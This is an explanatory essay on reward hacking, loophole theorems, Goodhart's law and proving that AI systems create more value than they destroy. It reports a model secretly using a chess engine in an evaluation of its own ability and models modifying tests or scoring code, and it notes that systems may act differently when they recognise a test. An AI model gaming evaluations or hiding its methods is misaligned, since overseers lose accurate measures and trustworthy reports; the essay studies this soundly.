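# Can an AI's objective be free of loopholes, and can it be proved to create more value than it destroys?

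## What counts as a loophole in an objective?

An objective, in artificial intelligence, is whatever a system's designers set it to increase, such as a game score, the ratings of human judges, or the number of software tests a program passes. It is nearly always simpler than what the designers care about, and a capable system can score well on it while doing something they didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Some theorems show that almost no objective is immune, while others show that the damage stays small under certain conditions. A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates the terms needed to understand these theorems.

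Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of Astra's ability to play chess, meant to measure how well it could beat the best chess algorithms. Astra also had access to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Astra had beaten the opponent, as the prompt required, but the evaluators had learned nothing about how well Astra itself plays chess.

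Hoang then wondered whether the prompt was fair, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. So Hoang defined "own ability" in the prompt as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. In five further games, Astra never used the engine, and lost. Five games is a small sample (a true rate of 45% would still produce zero out of five about one time in twenty), but the drop from 20 out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance.

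If the evaluators had been happy with engine use, the first twenty games would have been a success. Whether there was a loophole depended on what they wanted, so nobody could have determined that from the prompt alone.

### Definitions, with two trains

*True value* means how good an outcome is by the relevant human standard, whether or not anyone can write that standard down. The *proxy* is the objective that the system optimises instead. People write some proxies by hand and derive others from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score highly with that second model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that proxies are used because real human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard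 to observe. But a proxy loses information, so a weak judge can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

A small example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remaining definitions. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI system sets its two switches.

| Setting | Result | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
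| Both trains go straight | No delay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | Some delay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | More delay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | Crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, or the probability of each action it could take. Here a policy is four probabilities, one per setting. Its *expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value times that outcome's probability. A policy that picks each setting with equal probability has an expected true value of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and an expected proxy score of 0.75.

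V(a) is the expected true value of a policy a, and U(a) is its expected proxy score. A *loophole* is a policy a with a higher proxy score than some other policy b but a lower true value: U(a) > U(b) but V(a) < V(b). "Always turn both trains" is a loophole because it scores 1.0 on the proxy but has a true value of 0, while "always send both straight" scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.9. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if policies can randomise freely, every imperfect proxy has loopholes, except in trivial cases.

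A loophole can exist without ever being used. *Reward hacking* means using one to raise the proxy score in a way that lowers true value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure that drop relative to a "base policy", such as ordinary human driving. In their traffic simulation, the true goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but when a learning algorithm pushed hard on average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes ended up worse than under the base policy. Their definition also requires the proxy to correlate with true value under the base policy. This rules out cases where someone optimises the exact opposite of what they want, since the results will be bad but it would be odd to call that hacking.

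*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system selects for a high proxy score, measured against some unselected starting behaviour. Cross and colleagues ask three main things of any measure k of it. At k = 0 the starting probabilities stay as they were. Raising k never lowers the expected proxy score. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on outcomes with close to the highest score. One rule that fits, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × proxy score) and rescales so that the total is 1. Applied to the junction, starting from a random choice of setting, it gives:

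| Pressure k | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At k = 1, an inspector would see a better score and miss the small loss of true value. Every row uses the same proxy, and only the pressure changes. Someone who watches only the score would see it improve in every row.

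### Wishes, fragile value and Goodhart's law

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem before the systems that now exhibit it existed. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until an outcome it favours occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you tell the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added rule excludes one bad plan and leaves the others, because the person making the wish never thinks to list the plans that no human rescuer would consider. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

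That conclusion depends on the pump being very strong. The device multiplies the odds of outcomes by whatever preference the user enters, so a 99-to-1 preference for tails makes a fair coin land tails 99 times in 100. Suppose a fire crew had a one-in-ten chance of carrying your mother out, and the gas main had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding. With a 99-to-1 preference for the explosion, rescue by the fire crew would still be about a thousand times likelier. The explosion becomes likelier only when the preference passes 100,000 to one. The result therefore depends on the wording of the wish, the strength of the preference, and how likely each outcome was without the device.

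Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 because people had been citing it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. The essay's claim was about how much a system's goals have to contain. A system could predict perfectly well what people would think of the explosion without that judgement being part of its goals.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, made the bolder claim that leaving out a single component of human values can ruin everything. A mind with almost all human values except boredom would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not actual discoveries, and a third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one component whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

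These are examples, and Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence rested on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Readers objected at once. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. One commenter objected that the central claim, that a future without human values would very probably be dull, is not properly defined until somebody says how to list the possible goals. Another accepted that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would go badly, but thought it could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. I think both objections still have force against the sweeping version of the idea in the essay, but Cross and colleagues later made the idea precise enough to prove things about. In their terms, the junction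 proxy is *catastrophic*, meaning that enough optimisation pressure drives expected true value down to its worst possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimising.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

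*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. Garrabrant first set them out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks noise. Height goes with basketball ability, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who may be 6 ft 3.
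- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal held in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so forcing the proxy up does nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, and a chatbot that learns to write at length gets only the first.
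- Adversarial: somebody else has a reason to break the link. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional kind is everywhere and, as Garrabrant notes, the most benign. If noise is the only problem, the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet. With the other three kinds, optimizing harder can make the outcome worse. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation. They consider the extremal kind harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

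The adversarial kind once seemed unlikely in AI. Gao and colleagues defined it as a policy actively manipulating its proxy, and thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to try this. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR described models that tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, and often succeeded.

### Three faults that look alike

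Suppose the trains crash. From the trackside it is impossible to tell which of three things went wrong.

The objective may be wrong. In that case, the engineers wrote down the proxy in the table, which assigns 1.0 to a crash, and the system optimized it as written, so the remedy is to write a better objective.

The objective may instead be right, scoring a crash at 0.0, while training produces a system that pursues something else. Cross and colleagues base their work on a model of this possibility, in which training gives the system its own value function and the researchers can check only that it resembles the human one by some test. A test that allows a mistake on one setting in four will pass a system that assigns a high value to crashes. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the usual name for a learned goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues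 list the term among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. Treating the two as the same is a mistake here, because rewriting an objective that was already correct would not fix the learned goal.

A system can also fail when it has learned the right objective but has a wrong picture of the world. If somebody had wired both switches backwards, the system would send the command for "straight" and both trains would turn. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more natural example, which they classify as causal Goodhart. A planner has a sound objective, producing electricity, and uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but forgets that a field of windmills slows the wind.

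Two checks can, at least in principle, tell the three apart. The first is to score the actual outcome with the written objective. If the crash scores well, the objective is at fault. If it scores badly, the second check is to find out what the system predicted. The system has the wrong goal if it predicted the crash and went ahead, and the wrong picture of the world if it predicted a smooth passage. This second check is much harder because it requires reading a prediction out of a neural network. The chess games look like a case of a faulty objective, since the prompt rewarded winning and a clearer prompt stopped the behaviour. Astra's silence about the engine doesn't fit that explanation as well.

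### What a guarantee is

A mathematical guarantee is a conclusion proved to follow from listed assumptions. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular system satisfies those assumptions, and that question is usually harder to answer.

Here is a complete guarantee in one line. Assume that the proxy is never off by more than ε: for every policy, U and V differ by at most ε. Let a be the policy with the highest proxy score and b the policy with the highest true value. Then

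V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the assumption about error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest proxy score. So a system that maximises the proxy falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable value. If ε is 0.05 and the best achievable value is 0.9, the system delivers at least 0.8.

This proxy may still have many loopholes, because it can misrank any two policies whose true values differ by less than 2ε. But these loopholes are small, so an objective can limit the damage without being free of loopholes.

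In the junction example, the proxy is off by 1.0 on the crash, so ε is 1 and the theorem guarantees a true value of at least −1.1, which is correct but useless. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so the problem isn't limited to toy examples.

Every guarantee of this kind, including the one-line proof, depends on assumptions about human value, the optimiser, the world and the built system.

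It assumes that human value is a single fixed number for each outcome, and that the proxy's error has a certain shape. That shape can determine whether optimising the proxy raises or lowers true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimisation as keeping only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold m, and let m grow. If true value and error are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances 4 and 1 respectively, the average true value of the remaining cases is about 0.8m, or around 80 at a threshold of 100. In another of their models, huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows and tend to occur where true value is low. There the average true value can shrink like 1/m², from 1 before any selection to about 0.0001 at the same threshold.

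The proof assumes that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest proxy score. Other theorems assume a weaker optimiser, which lets them place weaker conditions on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate positively with true value under the base policy, but the objective must also penalise the system for departing from that policy.

U(a) and V(a) are expected values, or averages over what might happen, so they are accurate only if the probabilities behind them are. If the switches are wired the opposite way from what those probabilities assume, the arithmetic is still valid but doesn't describe the real junction.

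The built system is the easiest to overlook. In the proof, the letter a stands for an abstract policy. The system at the junction is a trained network running on particular hardware, and the proof doesn't show that it follows that policy.

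## What would have to be proved for value created to outweigh value lost?

A system that falls only slightly short of the best achievable value can still be worse than what it replaces. Suppose the junction had a better proxy, never off by more than 0.05. The best setting is worth 0.9, so under the one-line guarantee the system would achieve at least 0.8. If the signaller who works the switches today gets 0.85, the new system might make things worse without contradicting the theorem. A proof that a system creates more value than it destroys therefore needs a *baseline*, an outcome to compare the system with.

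Let X be the true value of what happens minus the baseline, so that a positive X is a gain and a negative X is a loss. Someone who promises that a system will do more good than harm could mean any of four things:

1. *Never worse.* X is at least 0 in every possible outcome.
2. *Probably no big loss.* With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no larger than some bound b.
3. *Better on average.* The expected value of X is above 0.
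4. *Gains outweigh losses by a margin.* Expected gain divided by expected loss is above some number R.

The expected gain G is the average of X with every loss counted as zero. The expected loss L is the average size of the loss, with every gain counted as a loss of zero. In symbols, G = E[max(X, 0)] and L = E[max(−X, 0)], where E means the expected value. The *gain-loss ratio* is G/L.

Since every outcome is either a gain or a loss (or neither), X always equals its gain part minus its loss part. Averaging both sides gives

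G − L = E[X], and therefore G/L = 1 + E[X]/L whenever L is above zero.

So the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the expected value exceeds the baseline. Investors have used this measure for decades. *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* (Bernardo and Ledoit, 2000) used it to judge how attractive an investment is, with a ratio of 1 meaning a fair price. *An Introduction to Omega* (Keating and Shadwick, 2002) named the same ratio Omega and let the investor choose the return it is measured against.

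### A 1% chance of disaster

Suppose a system has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. Its expected gain is G = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and its expected loss is L = 0.01 × 500 = 5. The ratio G/L is 1.98, and the expected change, G − L, is +4.9.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9.9 | 5 | 1.98 |
| Disaster twice as large | 9.9 | 10 | 0.99 |
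| Disaster twice as likely | 9.8 | 10 | 0.98 |

Either change turns a good bet into a slightly bad one. Engineers can probably measure the ordinary gain of 10 quite accurately, because it happens 99 times in 100, but the result depends just as much on an event they may never have seen.

This system fails the "never worse than the baseline" standard, but it meets a weak version of "probably no big loss" because it has a 99% chance of causing no loss. It would still meet that version if the disaster caused a loss of a billion. Conversely, a bet that has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10 million and otherwise loses 1 has a gain-loss ratio of about 10, but it almost always loses.

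A ratio well above 1 is needed because the probabilities may be wrong. An inequality in Bernardo and Ledoit's paper shows how much error a given ratio allows for. If each outcome's probability is multiplied by a correction factor, the new expected gain is at least G times the smallest factor, and the new expected loss is at most L times the largest. So a ratio of R or more stays above 1 if the largest factor is less than R times the smallest. In the example, the odds of disaster are 1 to 99, and the bet stays favourable until they reach 1 to 50, which is 1.98 times higher. If the engineers could be wrong about those odds by a factor of ten, they need a ratio above ten.

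A high ratio is worth proving about a system, but it would be a mistake to make the ratio the system's objective. The ratio ignores scale, so gaining two pence and losing one scores the same as gaining two trillion pounds and losing one trillion. It is also infinite for any gain without risk, however small. *Omega and Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Guez and Paris, 2019) cites a proof by Bernard and colleagues that, for investors who trade continuously, maximising Omega is an ill-posed problem and leads to excessive risk-taking.

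### Compared with what?

Whether a policy creates more value than it destroys can depend on the baseline. Suppose a policy picks one of the four junction settings at random, with true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Against a baseline of 0.4, its expected gain is (0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2 and its expected loss is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the ratio of gain to loss is 2. Against a baseline of 0.7, the expected gain is 0.2/4 = 0.05 and the expected loss is (0.3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.25, so the ratio is 0.2.

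The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Keating and Shadwick compare two investments that both return 2 on average, one with returns twice as spread out as the other. An investor who needs a return of 3 should prefer the more variable investment, because it is more likely to reach 3, while an investor who needs only 1 should prefer the steadier one. Similarly, a baseline above what either of two AI systems achieves on average will tend to favour the one whose results vary more.

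The obvious baselines, doing nothing and keeping the present system, are not necessarily safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI regulation where some danger comes from training stronger models and some from running existing ones, so a pause in development stops only the danger from training. Competition also complicates the choice of baseline. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in large enough markets, firms race to build human-level AI even when reaching it has negative expected value for them. A firm could defend its part in such a race by taking "a rival builds it anyway" as its baseline, but a government that could stop every firm would have no reason to accept that baseline.

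One of the two measures of loss in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* compares outcomes with the best achievable one. No outcome can count as a gain by that measure, so we can't use it to tell whether a system improves on the status quo.

A baseline also solves the problem that utility, the number decision theorists use to represent value, has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every true value in the junction table, or multiplying them all by 100, leaves the preferences unchanged. But a ratio of raw values changes when the zero moves. Sending both trains straight looks 2.25 times as good as turning only train 1 (0.9 against 0.4), and only 1.05 times as good after adding 10 to everything. Saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C is the same mistake. The gain-loss ratio avoids it because G and L contain only differences from the baseline. An added constant cancels in the subtraction, and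 a positive multiplier cancels in the division. Distortion, a ratio of average utilities used in voting theory, makes sense only after somebody has fixed the zero.

### Whose gains cancel whose losses?

Suppose a system makes one person better off by 10 and another worse off by 4. If we count each person separately, the gain is 10 and the loss is 4, so the ratio of gain to loss is 2.5. If we first add the two changes together, the gain is 6 and the loss is zero, so the ratio is infinite. The difference between gain and loss is 6 with either method.

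Netting, which means cancelling gains against losses before calculating the ratio, subtracts the same amount from G and L and so always pushes the ratio further from 1. If only 3 of the 4 cancelled, a ratio of 10/4 would become 7/1. Because netting makes any favourable ratio look better, a developer who reports a ratio without explaining what cancelled has left out something important. A promise that a system is "never worse" requires that nobody lose if it applies to each person, but if it applies only to the total, it allows any harm to one person that a larger benefit to others outweighs.

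A gain to one person doesn't by itself compensate another, although adding up benefits across people is a respectable moral position and a rule that nobody may ever lose would block nearly every policy. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household facing an AI boom that makes the economy as a whole richer. In the bad version of the boom, total consumption doesn't fall, but the household's share of the economy shrinks so much that its own consumption does. If the household could insure against this, it would keep its old share and gain with everyone else. Without insurance, a sufficiently risk-averse household would permanently give up a fraction of its consumption to stop AI development.

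### A cap on losses is not enough

If the baseline is doing nothing, leaving an AI system switched off is an easy way to guarantee that it is never worse than the baseline and has no risk of a big loss. But the switched-off system isn't better on average, because its expected change is exactly 0, and its gain-loss ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

To prove that a system does more good than harm, engineers need to prove a minimum for the expected gain as well as a maximum for the expected loss. Suppose they prove that there is a 99% chance of losing no more than 1. To limit the expected loss, they must also prove that the loss can never exceed some amount, say 500. The expected loss is then at most 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6, and showing that the expected gain is more than 6 would complete the proof. Theorems about quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of a trusted range of behaviour,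 give a maximum for the expected loss, but the gain needs a separate argument.

The floor on value created is often harder to prove than the cap on value lost, because caution is an easy way to satisfy the cap. An assistant that refuses every request won't help anyone build a weapon, but it is also useless for ordinary tasks like filing a tax return.

### Why not just test it?

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, how high could its failure rate p still be? The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. (The approximation is poor for very few tests: for the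 five chess games without an engine it gives 60% instead of 45%.)

This is good enough for moderate disasters. The bet that gains 10 or loses 500 breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1 in 51, and about 150 tests without a disaster would rule out a higher chance.

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the value a disaster would destroy. If a disaster destroys a million times as much value as an ordinary success creates, the system is worthwhile only if disasters happen less than about once in a million uses. Showing that takes about 3 million tests without a disaster, or nearly six years of testing at one a minute. Showing that the system creates more than ten times as much value as it destroys takes about 30 million.

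Computers can run tests much faster than that, but the rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Copies of a single model share its flaws, so a thousand copies passing the same test may provide little more evidence than one. A system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. And if the disaster is irreversible, nobody can run the test for real, so the evidence has to come from a simulation, which might leave out the cause of the disaster.

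Proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers could prove that a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and that the failures are independent, they could test each safeguard separately. Around 3,000 clean tests of each would suggest a disaster rate below one in a million (with somewhat less than 95% confidence, since the limits on both failure rates have to hold). The proof of independence would replace nearly 3 million tests, but any hidden common cause of failure would invalidate the proof.

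### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Now suppose that losses have no upper limit, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so L is infinite and no finite gain can outweigh it. If each disaster were 20 times less likely than the one before, rather than ten, the contributions would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and L would be only 2. When losses have no limit, a proof therefore has to show that the probabilities keep shrinking fast enough as the losses grow, even for events too rare to measure.

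Philosophers disagree about whether such remote possibilities should carry this much weight. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that they should. *Fanaticism* here is the view that for any modest benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the benefit for certain. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can save one life for certain or fund research that has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for disasters, where for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

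Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but argues that the alternatives are worse. One argument uses a chain of trades, each of which cuts the chance of success by 1% in exchange for a vastly larger prize. Each trade seems reasonable, but after about 23,000 of them, the chance is below 1 in 10^100. Anyone who wants to stop must refuse one of the trades, although it looks as attractive as the one before. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

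Critics avoid this in two main ways. Some ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The result then depends on how finely one divides up the risk, which is awkward for safety. If the cut-off is one in a million, a disaster that could happen in 10,000 different ways, each with a chance of one in two million, seems to vanish from the calculation even though its total probability is 0.5%. Others, including many economists, put limits on utility. If no outcome can be worse than −M, an event with probability 10^−100 can add at most M × 10^−100 to the expected loss.

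The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. According to the online *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics should leave some of these choices unranked, so that rationality requires neither accepting nor refusing the gamble. The dispute is still open, and Cross and colleagues cite a direct 2025 rebuttal of Wilkinson by Bottomley and Williamson.

Limits on value are the most convenient choice for proofs about AI, and Cross and colleagues' results all concern bounded value. They point out that without a limit, an optimiser could keep raising its expected score by putting a tiny probability on better and better outcomes while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones. But assuming a limit is a substantive claim about what matters. Someone who thinks that losing a billion lives is a thousand times worse than losing a million will want to know where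 the limit is and who chose it.

### An estimate is not a proof

Economists have tried to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of human extinction. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year but carries a probability δ of ending humanity for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly v = 6 times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile as long as

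g > δ × v.

With δ = 1%, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6%, a ratio of 1.67. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how people value money, society should then keep using AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With δ = 2%, the ratio is 0.83 and society should stop at once. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up".

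The algebra is valid but doesn't determine the value of δ. It does show which assumptions matter. In a second version of the model, humanity faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
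|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives only finite utility. At γ = 1 utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result, another case of fanaticism, unappealing. When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does, because years of life gained and years lost to extinction are measured in the same units.

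Whether to reduce the risk seems to depend less on these assumptions than whether to accept it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that such spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low.

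Gan's model is closer in form to a guarantee. Gan uses it to test whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. That depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows, so the promise has to hold for every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out. In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, research at the assumed productivity would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger that much. Development can take at most 30 months, so no policy can meet both limits if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

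Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises, provided productivity reaches a threshold no more than 21% above the minimum that any policy needs. At that threshold the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. Gan deliberately doesn't combine the risk and the lost services into a single number, so the model gives no basis for deciding whether the remaining 8% is worth accepting. If the catastrophe were extinction, then by Jones's table at γ = 2, an 8% risk would be too high for faster growth alone but well within the limit if AI also halved the death rate.

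## Can an imperfect objective be free of loopholes?

If a proxy had no loopholes, any change in behaviour that raised its score would leave true value at least as high as before. Engineers could then optimise it as hard as they wanted without weighing expected gains against expected losses. But Skalse and colleagues proved that, when a system can randomise freely, a proxy has no loopholes only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as true value does.

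They call a proxy and true value *hackable* if the proxy has a loophole, and *unhackable* if it has none. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one is better. Two kinds of proxy are easily unhackable. A *trivial* proxy scores every policy the same, which makes it useless as an objective. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies as true value does, which requires its designers to have got everything right. The hope was to find a simplified objective between these two that leaves out part of what people care about but never rewards making things worse.

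An imperfect objective can be free of loopholes when it ranks single outcomes. Suppose true value is a student's exam mark, and the proxy is whether the student reached the pass mark of 50. Anyone who passes has a higher mark than anyone who fails, so the proxy never puts two students in the wrong order. But ranking schools by their pass rates can put them in the wrong order. A school with two students who both get 49 has an average mark of 49 and a pass rate of zero. If its teachers coach one student to 50 and neglect the other, who drops to 0, the pass rate rises to 50% and the average mark falls to 25. A policy's expected value is also an average, so a change in policy can likewise raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true value.

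### A proof with two arrows

Take a policy and count how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation. (Later occasions usually count for less, which keeps the total finite.) These numbers are the policy's *visit counts*. To get the policy's expected reward, multiply each count by the reward for that action in that situation, then add up the results. If a policy sends both trains straight six times and turns only train 2 four times, its true value is 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 = 8.2. Expected reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, and the theorem follows from that:

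1. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each objective as an arrow whose coordinates are its rewards. One policy scores higher than another if its point lies further in the arrow's direction.
2. Suppose the arrows for true value and the proxy point in different directions, with an angle θ between them.
3. Rescale both arrows to length 1 and subtract the true-value arrow from the proxy arrow. This gives a direction in which to change the policy.
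4. A small step in that direction raises the proxy score by an amount proportional to 1 − cos θ and lowers true value by an amount proportional to the same number. Since 1 − cos θ is above zero whenever the arrows differ, the new policy is a loophole.
5. An unhackable proxy must therefore have θ = 0. Both arrows then point the same way, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

Some changes to a policy are impossible, because one action can become more likely only if another becomes less likely. So the proof uses only the part of each arrow that lies along possible changes. If that part is zero, the objective is trivial.

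The proof also requires the set of policies to contain an *open set*, meaning that a small step in any possible direction from some policy in the set leads to another policy in the set. The set of all randomising policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies within some small margin of the best score and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Restricting a system to good or almost predictable behaviour therefore doesn't remove the loopholes.

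*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently, by comparing the directions in which U and V rise most steeply at each policy. This proof doesn't require linearity, so it also covers systems that have the right objective but a wrong model of the world.

### A loophole that does no harm

Suppose a system can choose between three actions.

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
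|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 9 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but it ranks the coin flip above B. B is worth 9 and the coin flip only 5, so the coin flip is a loophole. The arrows for the two objectives are about 50 degrees apart. The step in the proof takes probability away from B and splits it equally between A and C. Taken as far as possible, that step turns "always B" into the coin flip.

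The proxy would be free of loopholes only if it scored B at exactly 9. In true value, B is worth the same as a gamble with a 90% chance of A and C otherwise, but the proxy scores B the same as a gamble with only a 10% chance of A. Any gamble with a chance of A between 10% and 90% is therefore a loophole. If the proxy scored B at 8.9, a gamble with an 89.5% chance of A would still be a loophole, although choosing it over B would lose only 0.05 in true value.

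Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in a shorter proof, for systems that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. If two non-trivial objectives are unhackable, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Under each objective, every other policy is worth the same as some gamble between these two. If the two objectives give different gambles for the same policy, a gamble halfway between them is a loophole. The proof doesn't cover a system that makes a fresh random choice at every step, which can behave differently. For example, flipping a coin once to choose left or right in a hallway is different from flipping it before each step.

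In this example the loophole does no harm, because a system that maximises the proxy chooses A, which is also the best action. Partial optimisation is safe too, at least with the Boltzmann optimiser. If the starting choice is random, expected true value rises from 6.3 at k = 0 to 7.7 at k = 0.1 and more than 9.99 at k = 1. It can never fall, whatever the starting probabilities, because the optimiser moves probability towards actions with higher proxy scores, which also have higher true value. So the theorem rules out more than is needed to prevent harm.

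Choices like the coin flip can also arise in practice. Suppose A is a complete cure, B is a disease that a daily pill keeps under control, and C is death. A doctor can't guarantee A, and may have to choose between the pill and an operation that cures half the patients and kills the rest. The operation scores 5 on the proxy and the pill scores 1, so a system that maximises the proxy operates, and true value falls from 9 to 5. When actions have uncertain results, a proxy that ranks every outcome correctly can still cause serious harm if its scores are wrong about how much better one outcome is than another.

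### What if the system has only finitely many policies?

A system with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many policies if it doesn't randomise. In that case, simplified objectives can be free of loopholes. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true value and almost any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true value.

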